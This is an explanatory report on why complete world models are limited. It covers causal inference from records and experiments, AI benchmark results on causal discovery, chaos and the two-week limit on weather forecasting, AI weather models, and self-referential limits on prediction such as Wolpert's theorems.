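A complete world model would have to predict the effects of every possible action, so it can't be built from a record of events alone. Laplace's intelligence doesn't have this problem because Laplace gave it the laws of nature along with the facts. A system that has only the facts needs assumptions or experiments to predict those effects.

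### Which kidney treatment worked better

*Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) describes a well-known comparison of two ways to remove kidney stones. Treatment A is open surgery. Treatment B, percutaneous nephrolithotomy, removes the stone through a small puncture in the back.

| Stones | A succeeded | B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
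| 2 cm or larger | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B with both small and large stones, yet B did better overall. This kind of reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*. It happened because doctors used A for 77% of the patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, and B for 76% of the patients with small ones. A's overall success rate therefore comes mainly from difficult cases.

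To estimate what would happen if every patient had the same treatment, one can weight each success rate by the share of all 700 patients who had stones of that size, which is 51% for small stones and 49% for large:

A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% ≈ 83%

B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% ≈ 78%

The adjustment swaps the two headline figures. It is correct if stone size influences both the choice of treatment and the chance of success, the treatment doesn't influence the recorded stone size, and nothing else influences both choice and success. These are assumptions about what causes what, and arithmetic on the table can't confirm them.

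Different labels on the same numbers would reverse the conclusion. Suppose A and B are drugs, patients get one or the other at random, and the first two rows are patients with low and high blood pressure *after* treatment. Then 263 of the 350 patients on A end up with high blood pressure, and 80 of the 350 on B. Lowering blood pressure is part of how B works, so adjusting for blood pressure would remove much of B's benefit from the comparison. The unadjusted figures are the right ones, and B is better. Hernán, Clayton and Keiding conclude in *The Simpson's paradox unraveled* (2011) that the paradox disappears once knowledge of the subject guides the analysis.

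That knowledge isn't always available. Bonovas and Piovani's second example comes from eight Dutch hospitals, where 3.3% of patients who received preventive antibiotics got a urinary infection, compared with 4.6% of the others. But when analysts separated hospitals with low infection rates from those with high rates, the patients on antibiotics did worse in both groups. Bonovas and Piovani treat the hospital as a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the treatment and the result, as stone size does. The low-infection hospitals gave antibiotics to 61% of their patients, and the high-infection ones to only 10%. These counts are also consistent with the antibiotics being the reason some hospitals had few infections, in which case splitting hospitals by infection rate is more like splitting patients by their blood pressure after treatment.

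Assigning treatments by lottery would avoid the problem. Neither stone size nor any other factor could then influence who gets which treatment, even factors that nobody recorded.

### What records can reveal with weaker assumptions

An analyst who doesn't know the subject can sometimes work out which of two things causes the other. To do so, the analyst must assume that the records include every common cause and that no two influences cancel out exactly.

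A burglar and an earthquake can each set off an alarm. In general, burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but once the alarm is ringing, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. This pattern shows that burglaries and earthquakes set off the alarm, rather than the alarm causing them. If the alarm caused them, the two would be related in general, because they would share a cause.

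Most patterns of association reveal less about the direction of cause. Suppose a heater warms a room and the warm room melts some ice. The heater and the melting are associated, but not once the room's temperature is known. The same pattern would appear if the melting ice warmed the room and the warm room switched on the heater, so it takes physics, not just the associations, to rule that out. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) therefore divides the task of finding causes into learning what one can from observation and then using interventions to settle the remaining causal directions.

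### Coping with change requires causal knowledge

The network that treated rulers as a sign of malignancy would do badly in a clinic where nobody photographs rulers. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to cope with changes like this. They treat each change as an intervention, such as fixing a variable's value, shifting it by a constant or adding noise. The agent is told what has changed but cannot practise afterwards. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To assess these patients without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

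They prove that, for almost every decision problem of the kind they study, an agent that makes the best decision after every such change must have learned a causal model. Its decisions reveal the causal links among all the variables that influence its score, together with their probabilities. As with the 2025 theorem about goals, the proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another.

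In the lamp example, suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing, without looking, whether lamp B is on. The experimenter announces that they will force B off with probability q and otherwise force A on. With the first wiring, B is on with probability 0.8 × (1 − q), so the agent should guess "on" until q reaches 0.375 and "off" after that. With the other two wirings, the probability is 0.5 × (1 − q), so "off" is the better guess for any q above zero. Someone who sees the agent switch at 0.375 can calculate 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8, which is the probability that B is on when A is forced on. Other mixtures of interventions reveal the other links.

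If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model may miss weak causal links, and its errors are at most roughly proportional to the shortfall. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to make nearly the best decisions after any of these changes.

The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the agent's surroundings, so it covers making a diagnosis but not switching on a heater. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to decisions of the second kind. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If the training data fit several causal models, as the lamp log does, an agent can't work out from those data which is right, so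 it can't cope with every change.

**New goals and new environments.** Richens and colleagues (2025) noticed that pursuing new goals in a fixed environment takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. They imagine a state with two variables, X and Y, where X influences Y within a single time step. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can plan for any goal involving X and Y, even though those probabilities don't reveal which variable influences the other.

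Suppose the warehouse has two buttons, each of which resets both lamps, and the agent knows how often each button produces each combination of on and off. It can work out which button is more likely to turn both lamps on, or to leave B on and A off, without knowing the wiring. It needs to know the wiring only when someone tampers with a lamp. A system could therefore do everything its owners ask in a stable factory, then fail when a supplier changes a part.

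### Finding the variables in the first place

So far, someone has always specified the variables. A camera supplies only pixels, and no doctor or engineer reasons about the effects of a single pixel. Researchers call the search for variables that capture causal structure *causal representation learning*.

In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone can't determine such hidden factors uniquely. The learner needs an inductive bias, or the data need some known structure. Suppose that a film of a forklift varies in only two ways: how far along the aisle the truck is, d, and how high its fork is, h. Both are measured in metres from their averages, and they vary independently with the same bell-shaped spread. A learner could describe each frame by d and h. It could equally well use

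u = (d + h)/√2 and v = (d − h)/√2

These are also independent, have the same bell-shaped spread, and are enough to reconstruct every frame. The film gives no reason to prefer one description over the other.

An intervention can let a learner choose between the two descriptions. Raising the fork by a metre changes h and leaves d alone, but it changes u by about +0.7 and v by about −0.7. A learner that assumes interventions usually affect one real factor at a time will therefore prefer d and h. Film from a second warehouse with higher shelves could also do this, because only the average of h would differ there. But if the second warehouse also had longer aisles and the truck's average position changed too, both descriptions would show two changes, which would make the comparison much less useful.

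Richens and Everitt describe how a second environment can also reveal the direction of causation. Doctors can't tell from one hospital's records of a disease and a symptom which causes which. Suppose they know that a vaccine has made the disease rarer at another hospital. If the symptom is rarer there too, and the vaccine doesn't affect it by another route, they can conclude, without diagnosing anyone at the second hospital, that the disease is a cause of the symptom.

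### How well AI systems find causes

Current AI models are much better at interpreting good evidence than at deciding what evidence to collect. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated systems whose variables had random strings for names, so that the models couldn't rely on what they had read. Each model had a budget for observations and experiments, and had to name the direct causes of an outcome and estimate their strength.

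In one part of the study, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ready-made experimental data. It found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the experiments had changed one variable and held the others fixed, and in 9 of 15 when the other variables had been free to respond. The second set of data was accurate too, but it mixed direct effects with indirect ones. If A influences B and B influences the outcome, changing A will usually change the outcome even though A isn't a direct cause.

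When the models had to plan their own experiments, 94.5% of the errors whose source Liu and colleagues could identify came from collecting inadequate evidence. A budget 125 times larger raised the success rate from 17% to 78%, but mostly by allowing more tests. Even with the largest budget, only 15% of the agent's attempts included a test that held the other variables fixed. Three models never ran controlled experiments until they were given a written five-step procedure. With it, their success rates reached 87%, 73% and 40%. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and identified the causes exactly every time.

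Astra's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because every variable was visible, the relationships were simple sums, and a textbook statistical procedure with the same kind of budget succeeded in 299 of 300 trials.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) sets a harder problem. The output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or data centre, has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find a remedy among about 25 controls. Some causes are hidden, some records have been filtered in misleading ways, and some controls improve the reported output without improving the real one. The researchers accept an answer only if the remedy achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the agent's account of the cause is largely right. GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its answers accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%.

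The two GPT models tested the right controls in the right direction about 90% of the time, but they tried a dose or combination that worked in only about half of their attempts. No model found a working remedy for more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56% when it could see its full history instead of only its own notes, so memory was part of its trouble, as it had been in ARC-AGI-3.

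Astra succeeded 53% of the time when only remedies were counted. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them succeeded 51% of the time. The script is poor at explaining its remedies, but its result shows that little of the success required sophisticated causal reasoning. *ACED* also includes questions and decisions that already specify the effect of interest. Gemini 3.1 Pro got up to 90% of these right, although its repairs were almost never accepted.

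Classical methods also did well against somewhat older models. Deb and colleagues asked agents to draw a complete causal diagram and scored them on both missing and wrongly added arrows. A standard algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for random diagrams. About two-thirds of the algorithm's arrows were right, compared with just over a third of the models'. Sonnet scored slightly higher, at 36.1%, when it wasn't allowed to intervene. Deb and colleagues present these figures as a calibration of their test, because its diagrams have so many arrows that guessing works too well.

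A good result can also hide a lack of understanding. *CausalGame* (2026) tested 30 agents on games with hidden biases. The best agent achieved a survival rate of 68.0%, while the highest achievable rates were 78% to 85%. But agents sometimes found a decent design by luck, and only 5% to 7% of all sessions earned credit for causal reasoning.

There is less evidence on imagining, and it comes from older models. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested it with computer code. Suppose a program doubles its input and adds a hidden number, and an input of 3 gave 10. To find what an input of 5 would have given, a model has to work backwards to the hidden number, 4, and then run the program again to get 14. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect when they only had to predict the effect of a change, but got fewer than half of the questions right when they also had to work backwards.

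### When experiments are slow, impossible or wrong

Better models will probably close much of the gap in planning experiments, but the results will still take time. Liu and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of cases an experiment needs in each group, n = 16σ²/δ², where σ² is the variance of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. A randomised trial of the two kidney treatments, with success rates of about 83% and 78%, would need about 870 patients per treatment. A hospital with 350 suitable patients a year would take five years to recruit them, however quickly a computer could analyse the results.

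Simulated patients are available immediately, but simulating them requires already knowing what the treatments do. Richens and colleagues note that when an agent must learn by interacting with its surroundings, the speed of those interactions limits how fast it can learn. Having to test combinations adds to the delay. In some of *ACED*'s systems, two controls have most of their effect when used together, so testing each one separately reveals little.

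Some experiments are impossible. Nobody can repeat the twentieth century without coal to see how the climate would have changed, or give half the world's countries a different central bank in 1929. Other experiments would be unethical, such as ordering people to smoke for thirty years. Researchers concluded that smoking causes lung cancer from other evidence, including the higher rates among heavier smokers, the falling risk among people who quit and the failure of rival explanations.

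For questions like these, a system has to find a comparison that already exists and argue that it is fair. *InterveneBench* (2026) tests whether models can design such studies for real government policies. GPT-5.1 scored 0.578, and dividing the work among several specialised agents raised this to 0.665. Both figures predate the latest models, which may do better. But even a well-designed study relies on an assumption that its data can't confirm. If one region raises its minimum wage and its neighbour doesn't, comparing employment in the two gives the right answer only if employment would have changed in the same way in both without the increase, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

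## Forecasting chaotic systems

A system that had identified every cause correctly might still be unable to forecast next month. Physicists wrote down the equations for moving air in the nineteenth century, and the equations involve no chance, yet nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day two months from now. The obstacle is deterministic chaos, which means that an exact description of the present would give an exact forecast, but a forecast from even a slightly inexact description stays accurate only for a while.

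### What a better measurement buys

How long a forecast stays useful depends on the *doubling time*, the time a small forecast error takes to double. Suppose the doubling time is two days and a forecast starts with a wind error of 1 metre per second. If the forecast is useless once the error reaches 8 metres per second, it stays useful for three doublings, or six days.

Now suppose that better instruments cut the starting error a thousandfold, to a millimetre per second. A thousand is almost exactly 2^10, so the error takes ten doublings, or about 20 days, just to grow back to 1 metre per second. The forecast now lasts 26 days. In general,

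horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

Each additional 20 days of forecast requires a starting error a thousand times smaller. A one-year forecast would need a starting error of about 10^−54 metres per second, which no physical instrument could achieve.

Two days is a realistic doubling time for differences between forecasts of large weather systems. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states and measured the variance of the wind between them. Once the variance was growing steadily, it doubled in about a day. Variance is proportional to the square of the differences, so the differences took about two days to double.

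If errors take a fixed time to double, the forecast horizon has no upper limit in principle, because more precise measurements can always extend it by another week. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a model with this property in 1963. In 1969 he argued that the atmosphere's forecast horizon does have a limit, which more precise measurements cannot extend.

### Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit

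Palmer (2024) explains the 1969 argument in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double roughly every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside each cloud double faster still. Motions of different sizes affect one another, so an error in an eddy soon leads to an error in the cloud and eventually in the cyclone.

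Palmer imagines a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that its forecasts are good for seven days and that the missing detail inside the boxes is its only source of error. Boxes half as wide would confine the error to smaller motions. But if errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of seven days. Halving the boxes again adds a quarter of seven days, and so on:

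7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 14 days

Even endless improvements never extend weather forecasts past two weeks. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) use the title phrase for an absolute limit of this kind, to distinguish it from ordinary sensitivity to the starting state.

The limit exists only if the gains shrink fast enough, as Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) explain in *Atmospheric predictability*. In Lorenz's calculations, each halving of the scale gained about 2^−β times as much time as the one before, where β depends on how the wind's energy is divided between large and small motions. For the division Lorenz thought relevant to the atmosphere, β is 2/3. Each gain is then 63% of the previous one, and the gains add up to 2.7 times the first. If less of the energy is in small motions, β is lower and the total is larger. At β = 0, every halving gains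 the same amount of time, as in the example with a fixed doubling time, so there is no limit.

Lorenz's model left out a great deal. In particular, it used equations for two-dimensional flow. The main objection, which Rotunno and Snyder (2008) describe in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he combined these equations with an energy distribution that doesn't suit them. There is also a mathematical proof that a two-dimensional fluid is predictable as far ahead as anyone likes if the starting error is small enough.

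Leung and colleagues reconcile the proof with Lorenz's result. The proof's guarantee becomes useful only when a model includes the tiny scales at which viscosity smooths out the air's motion, which no practical model can do. In a coarser model, if the small motions have enough energy, the forecast behaves as if the limit were absolute. Palmer says nobody knows whether the equations have such a limit in three dimensions. The question is related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's unsolved million-dollar problems.

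A butterfly in Brazil probably can't cause a tornado in Texas. *Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today replying to Palmer, argues that molecular friction, which dominates at such a small scale, prevents this. Even so, errors about clouds are enough to ruin a forecast.

The best evidence for a limit comes from detailed simulations. Selz and Craig ran ICON, a conventional weather model, from sets of slightly different starting states. The differences initially matched the uncertainty in today's estimates, and were then reduced in steps to a thousandth of that. The first tenfold reduction extended the forecasts by the amount expected if errors take a fixed time to double. But smaller errors grew faster, so further reductions helped less and less, and the forecasts approached a limit of 12 to 13 days. The most detailed version of the model could simulate individual storm clouds, but needed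 too much computing power for the longer runs. In that version, the variance between runs with the smallest starting differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining.

The exact number of days depends on how bad a forecast must be to count as useless, and Selz and Craig acknowledge that their threshold is arbitrary. In other simulations of the same kind, the limit was about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. All these estimates depend on the simulated atmosphere behaving like the real one.

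Larger errors still matter in current weather forecasts, not just tiny ones. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that large-scale errors in the starting state may often be what limits regional forecasts. Improving observations of large weather systems is therefore still worthwhile, perhaps until the observations are about ten times as good as today's.

### A ceiling for any intelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson use the physics of chaos to argue that there are limits to what any AI can predict. They imagine an intelligence with unlimited computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of nature. It can't measure the present exactly, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle leaves some uncertainty about atoms. In a chaotic system, that uncertainty grows until it affects things people can see. After that, the intelligence can't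 predict what the system will do, however long it thinks, because it could never have measured the facts it needs.

Suppose that each bounce in a pinball game multiplies an error in the ball's position by five. An error the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, would grow to 12 centimetres after 13 bounces. A player who somehow measured the position a thousand times more precisely could predict the ball's path for about four more bounces.

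Heninger and Johnson use the argument against the assumption that a superintelligence would be vastly better than people at nearly everything. It could do little better at noughts and crosses, because people already play almost perfectly. It would also have little advantage in forecasting chaotic systems, because even a perfect reasoner would do badly.

Heninger and Johnson then apply the argument to people. Single neurons, small networks of neurons and the neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically, though they can also be orderly. They think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate someone precisely over a long period, because it couldn't always predict their response.

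They admit that this step is unsettled. Atomic uncertainty can change what someone does only if it grows through proteins, neurons and whole regions of the brain without any stable process damping it on the way. Much of what people do is stable. A commuter catches the same train every weekday whatever individual neurons are doing, so the argument is stronger for the exact words of a conversation next week than for whether the commuter will be at work. Someone trying to manipulate the commuter may only need to predict routine behavior, such as going to work.

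The most useful reply comes from a commenter on the post, who argues that an AI could far surpass humans without being omniscient. The commenter's example is an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal. According to another comment, a sensible adviser asked to solve a problem would choose a plan that doesn't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

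Both sides can be right, because the limit on weather forecasting doesn't apply to other tasks, such as designing a vaccine. The best systems already give useful weather forecasts for nine or ten days, so with a limit of about two weeks, they can improve by only a few more days.

Heninger and Johnson also argue that chaos in the brain could make AGI harder to build, because an exact emulation might have to model proteins or even atoms. The same commenter doubts this, arguing that whatever the brain does reliably can't depend on the particular outcome of a chaotic process, so a machine could replace that process with a random number generator.

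### Starting states found in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026) challenge the two-week limit most directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, which was trained on ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They looked for better starting states rather than improving the model.

They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and traced the error back through the neural network to find which changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They then adjusted the starting state slightly in that direction and repeated the process many times. To keep the search manageable, they matched the first two days before extending the period three days at a time.

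They did this for 732 start times, two for every day of 2020. Adjusting each starting state to fit the following 14 days cut the average error on day 10 by 86%. The smallest improvement was 77%. For 61 of the start times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days. Those forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as ordinary ones on day 5. They remained useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days, and their skill was still statistically detectable on day 33.

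Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because the adjustments required knowing the future weather. The results show that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from certain starting states, but, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge, they provide no way to find those states in time. Adding only the average of all 732 adjustments to each starting state reduced the error by 1–2%, and even that average came from the same year's weather.

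The number-doubling rule from the start of this report can reproduce any sequence of coin tosses in hindsight. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part. If values of at least 0.5 count as heads and lower ones as tails, then starting from 0.6875 gives 0.6875, 0.375, 0.75 and 0.5, or heads, tails, heads, heads. Every sequence of tosses, however long, has a starting number that reproduces it. Somebody who has already seen the tosses can easily calculate that number, but this doesn't make coins predictable.

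Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's two starting states, six hours apart, to fit up to 128 later ones, so they could change only about 1.6% as many numbers as they had to match. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in the starting state, and on average they strengthened a tropical circulation that other evidence suggests is too weak in the reconstruction. These are good reasons to think the method corrected some real errors. But 1.6% is still roughly ten million adjustable numbers, and neighbouring points in the atmosphere usually have similar weather, so there is less to match than the raw count suggests.

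A more accurate description of the atmosphere should help any good model, so testing the adjusted states on a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, helps to separate the two explanations. After four days, the adjusted states reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. That was Pangu-Weather's best result, and some of its forecasts got worse. The comparison is a little unfair because Pangu-Weather accepts only one state from each pair and leaves out some of the variables. Even so, much of GraphCast's improvement probably came because the adjustments compensated for the model's faults.

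### AI weather models without a butterfly effect

Another objection is that GraphCast may lack the process by which small errors ruin a forecast. If so, its long forecast range may be a feature of the model and not of the atmosphere. Selz and Craig (2023) had already found this fault in the AI model Pangu-Weather. When they made the differences between starting states a thousand times smaller than usual, the differences grew rapidly in a physical model but only slowly in Pangu-Weather.

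Selz and Craig's 2026 study covers six AI models, including GraphCast, and finds that none reproduces the butterfly effect consistently. In some, such as Pangu-Weather and Aurora, small errors didn't grow rapidly at first, and there was no sign of a limit on how far ahead the weather could be predicted, as if better measurements could extend a forecast forever. Others seemed to have a limit. GraphCast's was about 15 days, but it came from numerical noise unrelated to rain or storms. In two of the models, the noise disappeared when they ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

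All the study's forecasts started on 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America, so its evidence is narrow. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, used the same date to test four newer systems that each produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should. But in NeuralGCM-ENS, the only system that started with very small fine-scale differences, those differences failed to grow quickly. The other three started with fine-scale differences already about as large as they could get, so the test reveals less about them.

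Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion from the missing error growth. They compared their forecasts with real weather, and they argue that if small errors always destroyed the large-scale pattern within two weeks, no starting state could have produced a useful forecast for a month. Perhaps small errors affect large weather systems only weakly, in which case the AI models are right to leave that growth out.

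The coin example exposes a gap in this reasoning. A starting state chosen in hindsight can compensate for later disturbances, even ones nobody could have foreseen. Selz and Craig consider the physical models more reliable on this question, and for now they seem right. The physical simulations give consistent results for how the errors grow, while the AI models' results can depend on the chip they run on.

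### Why less detail can give better forecasts

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the AI models are accurate for the same reason they lack a butterfly effect. The training data leave out fast, small-scale motions, so a network learns how those motions affect large weather systems on average, without having to track each one and take on its rapidly growing errors.

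They tested the idea on a standard artificial system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. They trained some networks on the slow variables alone, at widely spaced times, and others on all the variables at every time step. The networks with complete data reproduced the system's error growth much more faithfully, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

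The same trade-off seems to appear in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. The 24-hour version's forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, and small errors in them grew slowly. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the one-hour version on its own, small errors grew rapidly, as in the butterfly effect, and its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial system, because the one-hour version reuses its own output as input 24 times per forecast day, which gives errors many more chances to build up. It also generated fine detail that the training data barely contain.

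The researchers also trained a network to run the weather backwards. It reconstructed the past with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for an otherwise identical network that predicted the future. A detailed physical simulation can't do this, because friction destroys information about the past, and running friction in reverse makes tiny errors grow very quickly.

These results count against the idea that an AI should see as much of the world as possible. A model can forecast next week's large weather systems better with less detail. But the missing detail becomes a flaw when someone uses the model to estimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted at all.

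### How AI forecasts compare with physical ones

Edward Lorenz doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone, and a later estimate was that it would take 10^30 years of records. AI models now do it with about 40 years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would have to find a past day when the weather across a whole hemisphere was nearly the same. Neural networks can instead learn from similar events in different regions, so a limit estimated for one method may not apply to others.

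AI models now outperform the best physical models on the usual measures of average error for forecasts up to about ten days ahead, according to Chen and colleagues and Hassanzadeh and colleagues. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Leading forecasting centres have begun to use them in daily operations. Selz and Craig see no current sign that the missing butterfly effect harms these forecasts, because everyday errors in the starting state are far larger than the tiny ones they tested. They add that it might matter in rare situations, such as when a tropical cyclone moves out of the tropics.

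A forecast can have a low average error and still predict extremes poorly. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns with equal probability, bringing winds of 30 metres per second there and 10 in the other town. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and wrong by 20 in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 200. A forecast of 20 for both towns always has a squared error of 100. The second forecast has the lower error even though it describes weather that can't happen, and it would mislead a builder who must secure a crane in winds above 25.

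This helps explain why AI models that issue a single forecast tend to smooth out the weather and underestimate extreme winds and rain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that AI models do poorly on extremes with no precedent in their training data, the cases where a warning may be most useful.

### What stays predictable

Forecasters deal with the problem of the two towns by running an *ensemble*, typically about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If half the forecasts have the storm hitting one town and half have it hitting the other, forecasters give each town a 50% chance of a storm. The spread of the ensemble also shows how predictable the weather is on a given day, since the forecasts stay close together in some conditions and quickly diverge in others.

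A probability can be enough to act on. Palmer describes relief agencies that used to wait for a disaster before sending supplies and now send them once the forecast probability passes a threshold set in advance. If sending supplies early costs £1 million and saves £5 million if a storm arrives, it pays to send them whenever the chance of a storm exceeds 20%.

AI ensembles have become good at this, although their forecasts may differ from one another in unphysical ways. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post about a study of the AI model GenCast, says that the model's ensembles often beat traditional ones on standard measures. But GenCast fails to reproduce the sharp, thread-like structures in the core of the jet stream and produces something like television static instead.

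Averages remain predictable for longer than individual days. Under the doubling rule, for example, knowing the starting number to only four decimal places isn't enough to predict whether the fiftieth value will be above 0.5, but for almost every starting number, half of all the values will be. Similarly, a forecaster can't say what the temperature in London will be next 14 July, but can be confident that July will be warmer there than January. Leung and colleagues report that forecasting skill beyond the usual limit comes mainly from averaging over time and from slowly changing parts of the climate.

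Lorenz (1975) distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first is a prediction of how the climate will develop from present conditions. The second is a prediction of how its long-run statistics would change if something outside the system changed, such as the strength of sunlight. The butterfly effect doesn't rule out the second kind, because it doesn't require forecasting any particular day's weather. But we would need to know how the climate would respond to the outside change, and a record of past weather alone may not reveal that.

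Statistics can also fail. One of the two cases Heninger and Johnson name is a *multistable* system, which settles into one of several patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. For example, a pinball machine might have two closed chambers, with the ball hitting ten bumpers a minute in one and thirty in the other. If the bounces on the way in are chaotic, nobody can tell which chamber the ball will enter, and an average of twenty describes neither. Someone who has watched a thousand games can give the odds, but we can observe only one history of an economy.

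The other case is *non-stationary* chaos, in which the statistics themselves change unpredictably. An insurer may have set its premiums for a river that floods in 1% of years. If the chance rises to 3%, the premiums are far too low, but there is still a 40% chance of no flood in the next 30 years. The insurer could go bankrupt before it could detect the change from its own records.

An AI trained on the past may have the same difficulty when conditions change. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to simplified models that learned from data with some variables missing and failed to reproduce how the system responded to an outside influence. They warn that AI climate models could fail in the same way, because developers usually train them on data that lacks much of the fine detail. Leaving out that detail helps in forecasting next week's weather, but it may remove something that matters for predicting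 a climate nobody has yet observed.

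## Modelling people and the model itself

People, unlike storms, can react to forecasts about themselves, and they often change their plans as a result. A complete world model would have to predict those changes, as well as the behaviour of the machine it runs on, which is also part of the world. These requirements would limit the model even with perfect measurements, no chaos and unlimited computing power.

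### A lamp that does the opposite

Suppose a computer must announce at 11:59 whether a lamp will be on at noon, and somebody has wired the lamp to do the opposite of what the computer announces. Even with a perfect model of the lamp and its wiring, the computer can't make an announcement that comes true. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*, after a method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

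A second computer in another room can easily predict the lamp, as long as its forecast never reaches the wiring. Keeping the first computer's forecast secret doesn't help if the lamp's controller contains a copy of the forecasting program and has time to run it. The first computer could also avoid being wrong by giving no answer, so *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) requires a prediction by a deadline. For any fixed prediction procedure, the paper shows how to build a controller that makes an experiment record the opposite of the predicted result. Although the setting is quantum physics, the obstacle comes from self-reference, not quantum randomness.

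### Wolpert's theorems

David Wolpert, who proved the no free lunch theorem, extended the argument to every physical device that predicts, observes or remembers. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) describes such a device by two functions of u, the entire history of the universe. The setup, X(u), is everything people put into the device, including its data, its program and the question. The conclusion, Y(u), is +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". A device can *infer* a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?"

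Wolpert proves that for every device there is a yes-or-no quantity that it can't infer. One such quantity is −Y, the opposite of the device's own conclusion Y. To correctly answer whether −Y is "yes", the device would need Y = −Y, which is impossible.

Wolpert also gives a physical version of this argument, set in a universe without chance where a computer displays its conclusion at noon. Let H be the set of all states the universe could be in at one o'clock, according to the laws of physics, if the display shows "yes" at noon. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock. The universe will be outside H exactly when the display shows "no" at noon, so either answer is wrong. Even typing the correct answer into the program beforehand wouldn't help.

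Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, "in a limited sense", to think that enough knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction in a universe without chaos. The theorem applies to Laplace's intelligence unless it exists outside the universe it predicts.

Another of Wolpert's theorems is that two devices can't both infer each other's conclusions if people can set them up independently. If they could, some setup of the first device would make its conclusion always match the second's, and some setup of the second would make its conclusion always the opposite of the first's. Somebody could choose both setups at once, and the two conclusions would then have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

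Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, there is a device that can infer it, so the theorems exclude only a device that can infer everything. A question designed to defeat one particular computer doesn't matter for running a warehouse. The theorem about two devices matters more in practice, because it means that two rival trading firms can't both own an infallible predictor of the other.

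### Fitting a model inside the world

A model inside the world also has limited memory. A device with three bits of memory has 8 possible states. If the rest of its world is a single coin, the device and coin together have 16 states, so the device can't have a different memory for each one. Adding ten bits of memory would multiply both the device's states and the world's states by 1,024, so the world would still have twice as many.

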